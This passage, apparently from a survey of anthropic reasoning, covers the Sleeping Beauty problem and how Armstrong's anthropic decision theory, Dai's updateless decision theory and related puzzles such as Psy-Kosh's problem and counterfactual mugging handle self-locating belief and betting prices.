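When Schwarz applies EDT to the updating rule itself, he gets a credence of 1/2 on Wednesday. He suspects that CDT leads to the same credence but isn't sure how to show it directly. The two theories may therefore agree in this case, although they reach the answer differently. If they disagreed in another case, what Beauty ought to believe would depend on how she ought to choose. DiGiovanni finds that kind of dependence bizarre, but this would be a milder form of it, because Beauty would be choosing the rule for its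 accuracy and not for the money it earns.

In a reply to Schwarz's longer paper (2025), Ackermans argues that averaging makes Beauty's credence depend on details that shouldn't matter. Schwarz assumes that the researchers erase her memory on Monday night only if the coin fell tails. In David Lewis's version they erase it however the coin fell, and the averaging rule gives a credence of 1/3. In Elga's version they also erase her memory on Tuesday night if she woke that day, and the rule gives 3/7. These versions differ only in what Beauty will remember on Wednesday, and she knows at each awakening that it isn't Wednesday.

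Ackermans also imagines that tails leads to a million awakenings, and that the researchers immediately tell Beauty the date on all of them except Monday and Tuesday. When nobody tells her the date, she is in the same position as in the original problem. But the averaging rule now spreads half the total weight over a million days, only two of which are relevant to her, so it recommends a credence in heads of about 0.999998. Averaging only over awakenings that Beauty can't tell apart restores 1/2 in all these versions. Ackermans considers this repair the best defence of the halfer position that follows Lewis, but argues that the motivation for it calls for a further revision that rules the position out.

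## Anthropic decision theory: preferences in place of self-locating probabilities

A halfer and a thirder can disagree over whether Beauty should average or add the accuracy of her credences on the two mornings after tails. In anthropic decision theory (ADT), Armstrong treats a similar choice as a matter of her preferences. She may care about her copies' total gain or their average gain. He argues that once this is settled, she can work out what to pay for the coupon without a credence about which awakening this is and without deciding between SSA and SIA.

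The theory has four inputs: the non-anthropic probabilities of the worlds, Beauty's preferences, the fact that her copies are identical to her, and the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility, where utility measures how much she values an outcome. Armstrong developed the theory in posts on the forum LessWrong in 2011. He later published the paper as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, as he notes in *Publication of "Anthropic Decision Theory"*.

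### Why Armstrong sets self-locating probabilities aside

Probabilities are often explained as long-run frequencies. Suppose Beauty goes through the experiment 1,000 times and guesses "tails" whenever she wakes. The coin lands tails in about 500 trials, so she is right in about half of the 1,000 trials. But she wakes about 1,500 times, and about 1,000 of those awakenings follow tails, so about two thirds of her guesses are right. Both frequencies are correct, and neither is a better candidate for the probability of tails.

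Armstrong finds the same ambiguity when probability means degree of belief. Someone with well-calibrated beliefs who gives a statement a probability of 1/2 expects to be wrong half the time, but that could mean half the times she makes the estimate or half the trials. He also argues that we shouldn't expect to have good intuitions about which of two copies we will be, because our sense of who we are evolved to help us plan in a world without duplicating machines or amnesia drugs. A defender of self-locating credences could reply that this makes the question hard but doesn't show that it has no answer.

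His argument about betting is stronger. Dutch books are among the main reasons to think that a rational agent must have probabilities, but in these cases they depend on how much the copies value each other. In Hitchcock's Dutch book, if the coin lands tails, Beauty wins $15 on Sunday's bet but loses $10 at each of her two awakenings. If she counts Sunday's bet and the bet she is making now, but doesn't care about the other awakening, she is $5 up after tails, so she no longer faces a guaranteed loss even though her credence hasn't changed.

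Adlam (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *Against Self-Location*, using a case with only one possible world. Scientists make five copies of a sleeping woman and destroy the original. They assign the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 to the copies at random and keep them in comas for a year, feeding each in proportion to her number, so the copies wake with very different masses. Each copy has to bet on her number before she can find out how heavy she is. All five are in the same state of mind and make the same bet. If they want as many winners as possible, they should bet on 1, because two of them will win. If they think a win matters more when the winner is heavier, and copy 10 is more than twice as heavy as a copy numbered 1, they should all bet on 10.

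In general, if the copies give the winnings of copy *i* a weight of *c*ᵢ, they should bet as if each had a credence in being copy *i* equal to *c*ᵢ divided by the sum of the weights. The credence follows from the weights, so no experiment could correct it. With an ordinary coin, someone who knows what she wants still has to find out how often it lands heads. Adlam applies the same point to one person at different times, since a woman who wakes twice isn't obliged at either awakening to care about her winnings at the other. The argument doesn't cover mixed cases like Sleeping Beauty, where the uncertainty is partly about the world, so it doesn't show that Beauty can give heads any credence she likes.

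DiGiovanni would object that how a coin landed has nothing to do with whom Beauty cares about. Readers made a related complaint about *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory*, a later post in which Armstrong applies ADT to several puzzles. One said that he was mixing anthropics with morality, and that a theory of anthropics should not depend on morality. Armstrong replied that an ordinary probability is roughly an answer to "what do I expect to see?", and that one can make this precise by penalizing wrong predictions. When there are several copies, one has to decide whether to add their penalties, which gives SIA, or average them, which gives SSA.

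Another reader defended him with an example without copies. Agent A guesses how a fair coin landed. If A correctly guesses heads, A gets $100. If A correctly guesses tails, two strangers, B and C, get $100 each. What A should guess depends on how much A cares about B and C, and nobody concludes that this confuses decision theory with morality. This is a good defence of ADT as a theory of choice, but it doesn't help someone who has no bet to make and wants to know what to believe about the coin.

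### Three principles

Armstrong derives Beauty's choices from three principles, though not every case needs all three. The first, anthropic diachronic consistency, is that an agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her future copy won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences. Beauty can therefore decide on Sunday what she will do when she wakes, either by leaving money with someone who will release it only on certain conditions or by resolving to be consistent. Without such consistency, an outsider who can predict how her preferences will change can sell her something now and buy it back for less later. Beauty can't commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday, because the drug makes her forget the commitment.

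A reader of the post *Anthropic Decision Theory III* (Armstrong, 2011) objected that Beauty has different information once she wakes. Suppose that everyone's lives together contain a trillion days if the coin lands heads, and a trillion and one if it lands tails because of the extra awakening. If Beauty treats her current day as a random one of those days, it is almost twice as likely to be a day in the experiment after tails as after heads. She should then give tails a credence of about 2/3 when she wakes, up from about 1/2 on Sunday. New information of this kind may give an agent good reason to change her plan.

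The objection matters in practice if Beauty also counts both coupons, because she would then pay up to 80p on waking, although on Sunday she would have wanted to stop at 67p. To fix this, a reply in the same thread suggests that the earlier self could commit to a rule that assigns a decision to each piece of information the later self might have. The two selves would then no longer need to know the same things. This brings the principle close to updateless decision theory (UDT), which is more general. Armstrong considers ADT the anthropic version of UDT. The fix won't satisfy DiGiovanni, who denies that a plan's value on Sunday gives Beauty a reason to follow it on Monday.

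The second principle, irrelevant outside details, is for cases like the incubator, where nobody exists beforehand to make a commitment. If two problems have identical agents who face the same choices, with the same consequences and the same probabilities, the agents should decide alike in both. One can therefore imagine an original Beauty whom the machine copies on tails, ask what she would have wanted, and apply the answer to the real incubator. To motivate the principle, Armstrong supposes that Beauty has forgotten everything before Monday and that someone offers to sell her those memories back for as long as she needs to decide. It seems she shouldn't pay, because nothing in them would help her.

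In an earlier post, Armstrong concedes that some readers may find this kind of principle too strong, since it assumes that adding or removing copies makes no difference to what the others should do. He offers an equivalent version in which identical agents with the same preferences decide as if they were one agent controlling all their decisions. He writes that they would choose this way if they could coordinate without finding out how many of them there were. A causal theorist could object that, although Beauty's commitment on Sunday would cause both later purchases, neither person in the incubator controls what the other does.

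The third principle, irrelevant inside details, is the most controversial. Some combinations of decisions are impossible for identical copies, such as one copy buying and the other refusing. Under this principle, if two situations have the same setup and give every agent the same utility in each possible combination, the agents should make the same decision in both. Armstrong needs it only for selfish copies, who want different things and so can't rely on a shared plan.

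Armstrong's principle implies that identical copies should act the same way in two games that a causal theorist would treat differently. In each game, two identical copies choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. In the first game, if only one copy defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In the second, both get nothing if their choices differ. Identical copies always choose alike, so the games differ only in outcomes that cannot happen. For a causal theorist, however, a copy in the first game gains by defecting whatever the other does, while a copy in the second should cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate.

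Armstrong accepts that his principle seems to build in evidential decision theory. He answers that all agents, causal or not, would want others to follow it, including their own future copies, so selfish agents could regard it as a deal that benefits everyone. This is unlikely to persuade a causal theorist, who can agree that she would be better off if every copy followed the principle and still think that her own compliance does not cause the other copies to comply.

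*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* takes Armstrong's side against her for a different reason. It says causal decision theory suits problems in which the relevant factors are already in the past, where the present choice can't affect them. On Monday, however, Tuesday's decision is still to come. That doesn't seem to matter much to a causal theorist, who cares whether one purchase causes the other. After the drug, a purchase on Monday has no more effect on Tuesday's than Tuesday's has on Monday's.

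The phrase "the same setup" in the third principle also matters, because it has to cover the number of people in each world. Suppose the two-person tails world were replaced by two one-person worlds, each as probable as the heads world. Every individual would face the same gains and losses, but an agent who averages over the people in each world would pay up to 2/3 for the coupon instead of up to 1/2. So one can't tell whether the principle applies to two situations without knowing how many people each world contains.

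### Prices for copies that share their goals

Identical people can have different preferences if they express them with words like "my". Armstrong's example is two nationalists who both believe in "my country, right or wrong" but live in different countries. Copies of Beauty who all want "everything for me" also have different preferences, because each copy's "me" refers to herself. He therefore begins with agents whose copies agree about which outcomes are better.

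A non-indexical agent wants the world to be a certain way and doesn't care about anyone's welfare, including her own. She might want as many paperclips as possible, or the highest value for a company's shareholders. All her copies' gains and losses go to her cause, so it gains 1 − 3*x*/2 on average, just as Beauty's total money did, and she wants them to buy at any price below 2/3. By the first principle, she can commit them on Sunday to doing so, and by the second, the same price holds in the incubator.

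A total utilitarian values the sum of people's welfare. After tails, two people each gain 1 − *x*, or one woman gains it twice, so the sum and the price she will pay are the same as for the non-indexical agent. Both are also the same whether she cares about everyone or only about her copies. Armstrong has to specify that a machine sells the coupon, because an altruist who bought it from a person would also care about the seller's losses.

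An average utilitarian divides the total by the number of people. Suppose she cares only about her copies and regards the Monday and Tuesday awakenings as two people, since neither will remember the other. After tails, each gains 1 − *x*, so the average gain is also 1 − *x*. Her expected gain is

1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* = 1/2 − *x*,

and she pays up to 1/2.

| What the agent cares about | Value of buying after heads | Value of buying after tails | Highest price | Highest price if tails brings *n* awakenings |
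|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cause that receives all the money | −*x* | 2(1 − *x*) | 2/3 | *n*/(*n* + 1) |
| The total welfare of her copies | −*x* | 2(1 − *x*) | 2/3 | *n*/(*n* + 1) |
| The average welfare of her copies | −*x* | 1 − *x* | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first two agents bet like a thirder who follows CDT, and the third bets like a halfer who follows CDT. None of them uses a self-locating credence. All three give the coin a probability of 1/2, and the factor of two appears only when an agent adds up the gains after tails. Armstrong also derives prices of 2/3 and 1/2 for two kinds of selfish agent, but he needs the third principle to do so.

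The causal theorist's objection therefore doesn't affect the table's prices for Sleeping Beauty, which follow from the first principle alone. In the incubator case, the objection applies to the second principle. A causal theorist could still pay 2/3 there by following SIA, but she would rely on the kind of credence that Armstrong wants to avoid.

### Outsiders and the reference class

A well-known difficulty with SSA is that its answer depends on how wide the reference class is, which the rule doesn't determine. Armstrong finds the same difficulty in the preferences of an average utilitarian.

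Suppose that she also cares about *k* other people, who exist however the coin lands and have no part in the bet. There are now 1 + *k* people after heads and 2 + *k* after tails. If her copies buy, the average loss after heads is *x*/(1 + *k*), and the average gain after tails is 2(1 − *x*)/(2 + *k*). The two worlds are equally probable, so the highest price is the one at which these amounts are equal:

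*x* = 2(1 + *k*)/(4 + 3*k*).

| Outsiders she cares about | Highest price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0p |
| 1 | 57.1p |
| 2 | 60.0p |
| 10 | 64.7p |
| 100 | 66.4p |
| No limit | approaches 66.7p |

When there are many outsiders, the extra copy hardly changes the population size, and the agent divides by almost the same number in both worlds. The second coupon still adds its full value to the total, so she behaves almost like a total utilitarian.

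Now suppose that a halfer who follows SSA includes the same *k* people in her reference class. The chance that a random member of the class is an awakened Beauty is 1/(1 + *k*) after heads and 2/(2 + *k*) after tails. When she finds that she is an awakened Beauty, her credence in tails becomes

[2/(2 + *k*)] / [2/(2 + *k*) + 1/(1 + *k*)] = 2(1 + *k*)/(4 + 3*k*),

which is exactly the average utilitarian's price. The reader who imagined a trillion days of life was using this formula with a very large *k*. An average utilitarian divides by the size of the population to get an average, and SSA divides by the same number to get the chance of being a given person.

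Armstrong's version of the problem is easier to accept, since it is less strange for an agent to choose whom she cares about than to choose which observers she might have been. But it is still odd that a hundred strangers unaffected by the bet raise the price she will pay by about 16p, and that she has to know roughly how many there are. The table also gives a reason to be careful with the principle of irrelevant outside details. If the imagined original Beauty were an additional person who exists in both worlds, rather than one of the people in the experiment, her presence would raise an average utilitarian's price in the incubator from 50p to 57p.

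### The Doomsday coupon

Averaging has larger effects when the bet concerns population size. The Doomsday argument is an argument from SSA that humanity will probably die out sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. In a simple form, our position in the sequence of human births is more likely if there will be few humans in total than if there will be many. Since the number of past humans is fairly certain, a smaller total means fewer still to come.

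Armstrong looks for a choice that would correspond to this belief. An event X has probability *p* and ensures that humanity survives. If X happens, there will be *L* humans in total, and otherwise there will be only *S*, a smaller number. A second, independent event Y also has probability *p*. The agent chooses between a coupon that pays £1 if X happens and one that pays £1 if Y happens.

An average utilitarian divides the £1 by the number of humans there will have been. The X coupon pays only in the larger population, so its expected value is *p*/*L*. The Y coupon pays with probability *p* in either population, so its expected value is

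*p* × [*p*/*L* + (1 − *p*)/*S*].

This is more than *p*/*L*, because *S* is smaller than *L*. She therefore takes the Y coupon, although X and Y are equally probable. A total utilitarian doesn't divide by the population, so she is indifferent between the coupons.

If *p* is 1/2, *S* is 100 billion and *L* is 10 trillion, the Y coupon is worth 50.5 times as much to the average utilitarian as the X coupon. She would also swap the X coupon for a guaranteed payment of about one penny. Someone who assumed that she values a pound equally in both outcomes would infer that she gives humanity a 1% chance of survival, the same figure that the SSA Doomsday argument gives for these numbers. But she believes the chance is 1/2, and values a pound less when more people exist.

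*Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory* treats other paradoxes of SSA in the same way. In one, a world government promises to create an enormous number of people if a gamma-ray burst hits the Earth, and under SSA the promise makes a burst less likely. For an average utilitarian using ADT, the promise doesn't change the chance of a burst, but the extra people would lower the average pain if one came. Armstrong gives a matching account of the Presumptuous Philosopher, Bostrom's example in which SIA makes a man almost certain that the universe is the larger of two candidates.

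A reader of the post objected that the Doomsday argument is about what a person should believe given their birth rank, regardless of whether they prefer totals or averages. The objection seems right. Armstrong shows that someone could bet as if they believed in doom without believing in it, so such bets don't support the argument. But to show that the belief is mistaken, he has to rely on his earlier claim that self-locating probabilities have no correct values.

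Another reader worried that ADT gives no way to identify a mistake. A couple who follow SSA and a couple of average utilitarians might make the same bets for different reasons, and the first couple could be wrong by their own standards. If both couples are described as average utilitarians under ADT, the first couple's error is excused by attributing to them a preference they don't have. Armstrong answered that the choice is correct for people who do value their pleasure that way, then admitted that he had misread which couple the reader meant.

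### Agents that are not identical

To extend the theory beyond identical copies, Armstrong defines a linking as any restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if both agents will make it true by believing it.

The version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 5 is a simple example. If both players believe that they will choose alike, each compares 3 for cooperating with 2 for defecting, so both cooperate. This linking is self-confirming because their choices make the belief true. If they instead believe that they will choose differently, each expects 5 for defecting and nothing for cooperating, so both defect and the belief is false.

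An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the non-anthropic probabilities of the worlds. CDT agents also have a self-confirming linking, in which each assumes that the other will choose as if their decisions were independent. ADT agents therefore look for a linking that is better for both of them than that one.

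Armstrong's example is a coupon bet between non-indexical agents who differ slightly. Each has an independent 50% chance of valuing a coupon at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because she likes the colour. Neither cares whether the other likes it.

When a coupon costs 60p, an agent who counts only her own coupon expects to lose 10p if she is indifferent to its colour, or 5p if she likes it, so both kinds of agent refuse. If they believe that they will decide alike, they count both coupons after tails. The indifferent agent then expects to gain 10p and the one who likes the colour expects to gain 15p, so both buy and their belief is true. At 68p, the same belief is false because they decide differently. The indifferent agent expects to lose 2p and refuses, while the other buys because her 5p of extra pleasure gives her an expected gain of 3p.

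Armstrong concludes that the agents can safely believe they will decide alike at prices below 66.7p or above 71.7p. Between those prices they can't rely on that belief, so each considers only her own coupon and refuses. They still behave alike in this range, but only because they don't assume they will.

The theory is incomplete for agents who differ more. Identical agents have nothing to negotiate about, because neither can expect to gain at the other's expense when both follow the same strategy. Agents who differ may have several self-confirming linkings to choose from and disagree about which is best. At 68p, for example, an agent who likes the colour would want a deal in which both buy, and one who doesn't would want both to refuse. It is also unclear whether they should make the deal before or after learning their own tastes. Armstrong says that to be complete, ADT needs an agreed way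 of dividing the gains. He assumes that one exists without working it out, and he also leaves unresolved the cases where a linking is likely but not certain.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, represent partial similarity in another way. They ask how far a causal theorist can match the best *ex ante* policy by adjusting her self-locating beliefs. In their model, a dependence function maps each policy the first agent might adopt to the other agent's probability of each act. Suppose a drug makes a prisoner choose at random one time in five. If she would cooperate with probability *p* without the drug, she cooperates with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1 with it.

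This approach allows for any degree of similarity, including the uncertain cases that Armstrong leaves out. It also avoids the problem of dividing gains, because the dependence function is part of the description of the situation and the agents don't negotiate over it. But someone has to supply that function, whereas Armstrong's agents are meant to work out for themselves which linking to accept. Cooper and colleagues also find that their approach can fail if the function has sudden jumps.

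### What the theory takes as given

In ADT, no credence depends on the number of instances, but the agent still has to know which decisions are linked and what their consequences are. For the non-indexical agent, the 2 in 2(1 − *x*) comes from the description of the experiment, which specifies two offers after tails.

In the thick-circuit case, a non-indexical agent pays up to 1/2, because a decision to buy brings only one coupon. The price is the same if the two sides of the thick wire are treated as separate agents whose decisions are linked, provided that the agent adds up coupons and doesn't multiply the payoff by the number of deciders. Either both sides buy or both refuse, and if both buy, the arm still collects one coupon. If a similar program controlled a second arm elsewhere, the agent would need to know whether that program's decision was linked with its own, and ADT has a full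 answer only when the programs are identical.

The agent's preferences also determine how payoffs combine, which can be by multiplication as well as by adding or averaging. In *Sleeping Kelly*, Beauty maximises the rate at which her wealth grows, so her gains multiply, and her strategy on waking agrees with the one she would choose beforehand. If she stakes the same fraction of her wealth at each awakening, she still buys coupons only at prices below £2/3. But at 50p she stakes a third of her wealth, while a Beauty who values every pound equally would buy as many coupons as she could.

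Armstrong thinks that ADT also works with infinitely many observers, a case in which SSA and SIA break down. He says it works as before if the agents' utilities are bounded or the agents have a finite number of options. The second condition doesn't seem to be enough for a total utilitarian, since two options can each produce an infinite total, and she then can't use the totals to choose between them.

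A total or average utilitarian also needs to know how many individuals share the payoff. Suppose the coupon in the thick-circuit case gave pleasant experiences to whoever runs on the wires. A total utilitarian would then pay up to 2/3 for it if the thick wires held two individuals and up to 1/2 if they held one, but ADT has no rule for deciding how many they hold.

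## Policy selection: one choice for every instance

Updateless decision theory (UDT) starts with a single chooser, unlike anthropic decision theory, which starts with several agents and then establishes which of their decisions are linked. In UDT, the agent identifies with the one procedure that all its instances run, so there is only one choice, however many physical systems carry out that procedure. Wei Dai proposed the theory in August 2009 in a LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, though it got its name later.

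### The agent as a procedure

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a piece of code called S. S takes a string X, which contains all the agent's memories and sensory data, and returns a string Y, which is the decision. The world is a larger program that calls S wherever an instance of the agent makes a choice. Every call with the same X returns the same Y. The agent compares possible outputs by tracing how the world program would run given each one.

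Some programs never call S, but their outputs still depend on S's output. One might have different code but give the same output as S for every input, and another might always return the first bit of S's output. Choosing an output for S also determines what these programs do, and Dai calls the results logical consequences. No real agent could work them all out, so he gives his agent a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that supplies probabilities for what would follow from each output. He does not specify how this subroutine would work.

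On this view, Beauty doesn't need to wonder which awakening she is having. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, she can act as if no fact settled whether it is Monday or Tuesday, and until she learns the day, she is all her copies at once. This is hard to believe literally, since the researchers know which day it is. As a rule for choosing, it only requires her to evaluate her answer across every awakening in which she gives it.

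### From outputs to policies

In Dai's first version, the agent looks for the best output for the input it has received. He later noticed that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself when its instances receive different inputs. LessWrong's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, gives an example. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ.

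Let *q* be the agent's probability that it would choose $20 if it saw the other side of the coin. Choosing $20 is then worth 20*q* and choosing $10 is worth 10(1 − *q*), so the agent chooses $10 if *q* is below 1/3. It may reason the same way whichever side it sees, and then it always gets $10 when it could have had $20.

In the improved version, which Dai called UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy. It has four deterministic policies here. Taking $20 on both sides earns $20, taking $10 on both sides earns $10, and the two policies that treat the sides differently earn nothing. The agent chooses the first policy.

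In simplified form, the value of a policy π is

*V*(π) = Σ *P*(*w*) × *U*(*w*, π), with the sum running over all possible worlds *w*.

*P*(*w*) is the prior probability of the world *w*, before the agent takes any of its observations into account. *U*(*w*, π) is the utility of everything that happens in *w* if the procedure follows π, including the effects of every instance and of anything else that depends on the procedure. The agent finds the policy with the highest *V* and takes the action that policy assigns to its current observation.

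McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a more general version. He considers a list of world programs and the joint histories *E* they might have. A function *M*(*f*, *E*) gives the probability that *E* would occur if the algorithm implemented the input-output mapping *f*, so *M* accounts for both the prior and the consequences of *f*. The expected utility of *f* is the sum of *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*) over all *E*. Like the simpler formula, this one has no term for the number of instances. The simpler formula is enough when the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another and the agent knows what each policy would lead to in each world.

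An updateless agent still responds to evidence. Dai imagines drawing balls without replacement from an urn with five red and five white. The agent states a probability of red before each draw, and a logarithmic scoring rule rewards it for accuracy. The best policy is to answer 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, the same answers an updating agent would give. In a problem like this, the score for a prediction after one history doesn't depend on the predictions the agent would make after other histories, so the sum in the formula splits into a separate part for each history. In each part, a world's weight is its prior probability times the probability of that history in that world. Dividing these weights by their total gives the ordinary updated probabilities and doesn't change which prediction is best.

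The two methods can differ when the response to one observation affects what happens after another, or when several instances act in the same world. Conitzer's three-sided coin, with its white and black rooms, is an example. Always choosing Left is still the best policy, because choosing Left in one room and Right in the other earns only 5/3 on average. An agent using policy selection therefore chooses Left, whereas a halfer who followed EDT chose wrongly.

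### Psy-Kosh's problem

Policy selection can disagree with updating even when there are no copies, amnesia drugs or predictors. The LessWrong user Psy-Kosh devised a puzzle that shows this, and *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates it in simpler terms. Ten people want a charity to receive as much money as possible. They go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. On heads he makes one person, chosen at random, a decider, and on tails he makes nine people deciders. He tells each person her own status but nobody else's, and each decider answers "yea" or "nay".

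If the sole decider after heads answers "yea", the charity receives $100. If all nine deciders after tails answer "yea", it receives $1,000. If every decider answers "nay", it receives $700 however the coin landed. If the deciders disagree, it receives nothing.

Suppose the ten people agree on a plan beforehand. Their best policy is to answer "nay" whenever they are deciders, which gives the charity $700. If they all answer "yea" instead, the charity receives 1/2 × $100 + 1/2 × $1,000 = $550 on average. Randomising makes disagreement more likely, and if each decider tossed her own coin, the average would fall to about $202.

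One of them then learns that she is a decider. She had a 1 in 10 chance of being one after heads and a 9 in 10 chance after tails, so her credence in tails rises to 90%. If she assumes that any other deciders will answer as she does, "yea" seems to be worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $910, which is more than $700. But every decider can reason the same way, and if they all answer "yea", the charity receives only $550 on average.

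Readers had to find the error in the second calculation without appealing to UDT. Her credence in tails is correct, because if the ten played the game many times, nine tenths of the occasions on which someone was a decider would follow tails. One reader pointed out that she leaves out the occasions when she is not a decider. These occur half the time, and heads is then 90% likely. If the others answer "yea" on those occasions, the charity receives an average of 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $190.

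| Everyone's policy | Average donation when she is a decider | Average donation when she is not | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "yea" | $910 | $190 | $550 |
| Answer "nay" | $700 | $700 | $700 |

After tails, nine people each treat the whole $1,000 as the result of their own answer, although the charity receives it only once. Another reader proposed that each take credit for a ninth of it. "Yea" is then worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000/9 = $110, and "nay" is worth 0.1 × $700 + 0.9 × $700/9 = $140, the same ratio as $550 to $700. The number of deciders has already raised each decider's credence in tails, and dividing by nine cancels that effect. Without the division, she makes the same double count as a Beauty who combines EDT with SIA, though nobody here doubts how many deciders there are.

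A follower of CDT avoids the double count by holding the other answers fixed, but her best answer then depends on what she expects those answers to be. If she expects any other deciders to answer "yea", her own "yea" is worth $910 and her "nay" only $70, because "nay" would cause a disagreement after tails. If she expects them to answer "nay", her "yea" is worth $10 and her "nay" $700. She should match the others in both cases, so a group of CDT followers could settle on either answer, including "yea", which averages $550. If she knows that the others will agree with one another but not on which answer, she should answer "yea" whenever she thinks the probability that they will answer "yea" is above about 45%.

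Policy selection gets $700 by treating all the answers as one choice. This assumes that the ten people reason alike or will keep to their plan, and ten strangers might do neither. One reader argued that, if the assumption holds, the problem is anthropic after all, because its difficulty comes from decisions that correlate with one's own, not from consciousness or the fact that one exists.

### The thick circuit with money as the only goal

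After tails, nine people choose and the charity receives one donation. In the thick-circuit case, there may be two instances after tails and there is only one coupon. Suppose the agent wants as much money as possible for its owner. If it buys at price *x*, the owner loses *x* after heads and gains 1 − *x* after tails, so

*V*(buy) = 1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = 1/2 − *x*.

Refusing gains nothing, so the agent buys at any price below 1/2. If the thick wires hold two instances, both choose to buy, but the arm buys only one coupon, so the gain after tails is still 1 − *x*. The same is true if they hold 1.78 instances or if no number is correct. In the last case, an agent that follows SIA has no credence to use, but an agent choosing a policy can still complete its calculation.

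Now suppose the thick wires lead to two arms, each of which receives its own offer. Deciding to buy brings two coupons after tails, as it does for Beauty, so *V*(buy) is 1 − 3*x*/2 and the highest price is 2/3. The price rises because the outputs have doubled, and it is the same whether one computer controls both arms or two identical computers control one each. With *m* arms after tails and one after heads, the highest price is *m*/(*m* + 1).

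To choose well in these cases, the agent must know what depends on its choice in each world, but it doesn't need to know how many instances make that choice. This result depends on the agent caring only about money. Dai has remarked that UDT turns anthropic problems into ethical ones, and an agent that cared about the welfare of its instances might still have to count them. An agent that wanted the money for "me" would also need to know whom "me" refers to.

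Knowing what depends on the choice can include knowing how the outputs of different parts vary together. Suppose engineers cut the thick wires and connect both halves to the arm, which buys if either half signals "buy", and the agent's policy is to buy with probability 1/2. The arm buys half the time if the halves share one random number, and three quarters of the time if each draws its own. An engineer can find the number of independent draws by testing the circuit, without a theory of what makes two instances distinct, so it is not simply the number of instances under another name. The number of draws also makes no difference to the best price here, since the value of buying is either positive or negative and a money-maximiser gains nothing by randomising.

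### Finding what follows the procedure

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent finds every place in the world program that calls S with its present input, which seems to require a count of its instances. But one programmer might describe the thick circuit with a single call to S, and another with two calls, one for each side of the wire, followed by a line that sends the arm a single instruction. Both programs give the same number of coupons for any output of S, so an agent that cares only about money doesn't have to decide which description is better.

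It does need a program that gets the coupons right, and the physical world has no labels showing which parts of it are calls to S. Dai's second major open problem is a related one, how to translate preferences about the physical universe faithfully into preferences about programs. A wiring diagram is enough to tell whether the arm follows the agent's procedure, but it is much harder to say whether a similar program in another building, or a person with similar habits, does.

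The agent can treat such doubts as ordinary uncertainty. Suppose that, after tails, a second program with its own arm also receives an offer, and the agent thinks this program will follow its decision with probability *r*. If the program doesn't follow it, what the program does is independent of the agent's choice and doesn't affect the comparison. On average, a decision to buy brings 1 + *r* coupons after tails, so the highest price worth paying is (1 + *r*)/(2 + *r*), or 60p if *r* is 1/2. That value of *r* reflects the agent's uncertainty about whether the second program will follow its decision, so it doesn't require half an instance.

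Some things depend on an agent's decision procedure although it is unclear whether they run it. Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. In this problem, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. If Omega is always right, a policy of paying has an expected value of 1/2 × (−$100) + 1/2 × $10,000 = $4,950. The policy is worth adopting as long as it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

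Omega might predict the agent's choice by simulating her in such detail that the simulation is another instance of her, or by using a shortcut that involves no instance. The value of the policy is the same either way. According to LessWrong, followers of CDT and EDT can also pay if they allow for the possibility that they are the simulated agent. For them, it matters whether the prediction involves an instance.

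Schwarz raises a deeper objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's theory, a close relative of UDT. The output of a fixed procedure for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the procedure returns "buy", then supposing that it returns "refuse" means supposing something impossible, and it is unclear what would follow from that.

A defender of UDT can reply that the agent doesn't yet know what its procedure will return, so it can assign probabilities to the consequences of each output, much as an evidential theorist does for acts. Soares, quoted in a LessWrong entry, recalls that Dai favours an approach like this. The reply is incomplete because it requires a theory of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, and according to the same entry nobody has properly formalised one. This gap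 matters most for distant programs and predictors. It matters less for the single arm, because any reasonable theory should imply that the arm buys when its controller signals "buy".

### Where the prior comes from

When an experiment uses a fair coin, its description gives the prior. A prior is harder to find for a question such as how large the universe is. An agent has no beliefs from before its own existence, and its present beliefs come from observation. If it formed them using SIA, they already give extra weight to worlds with more observers.

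Policy selection doesn't correct this, because the count can still enter through *P*(*w*). If the thick-circuit agent counts two instances after tails and uses SIA's credence of 2/3 as if it were a prior, it will pay up to 2/3 for the single coupon, and up to 4/5 with two arms.

In Dai's design, the programmers set the prior before the agent observes anything. They code the agent, S, with a list of the world programs it cares about and a utility function over those programs' histories. If S's preferences about each world are independent of the others, they amount to a probability for each program and a utility for what happens in it. S never has to count observers to find its prior. But its programmers have to choose the weights, and they are observers too. They could use a rule that ignores observers, such as giving simpler worlds more weight, though other programmers could reasonably prefer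 a different rule.

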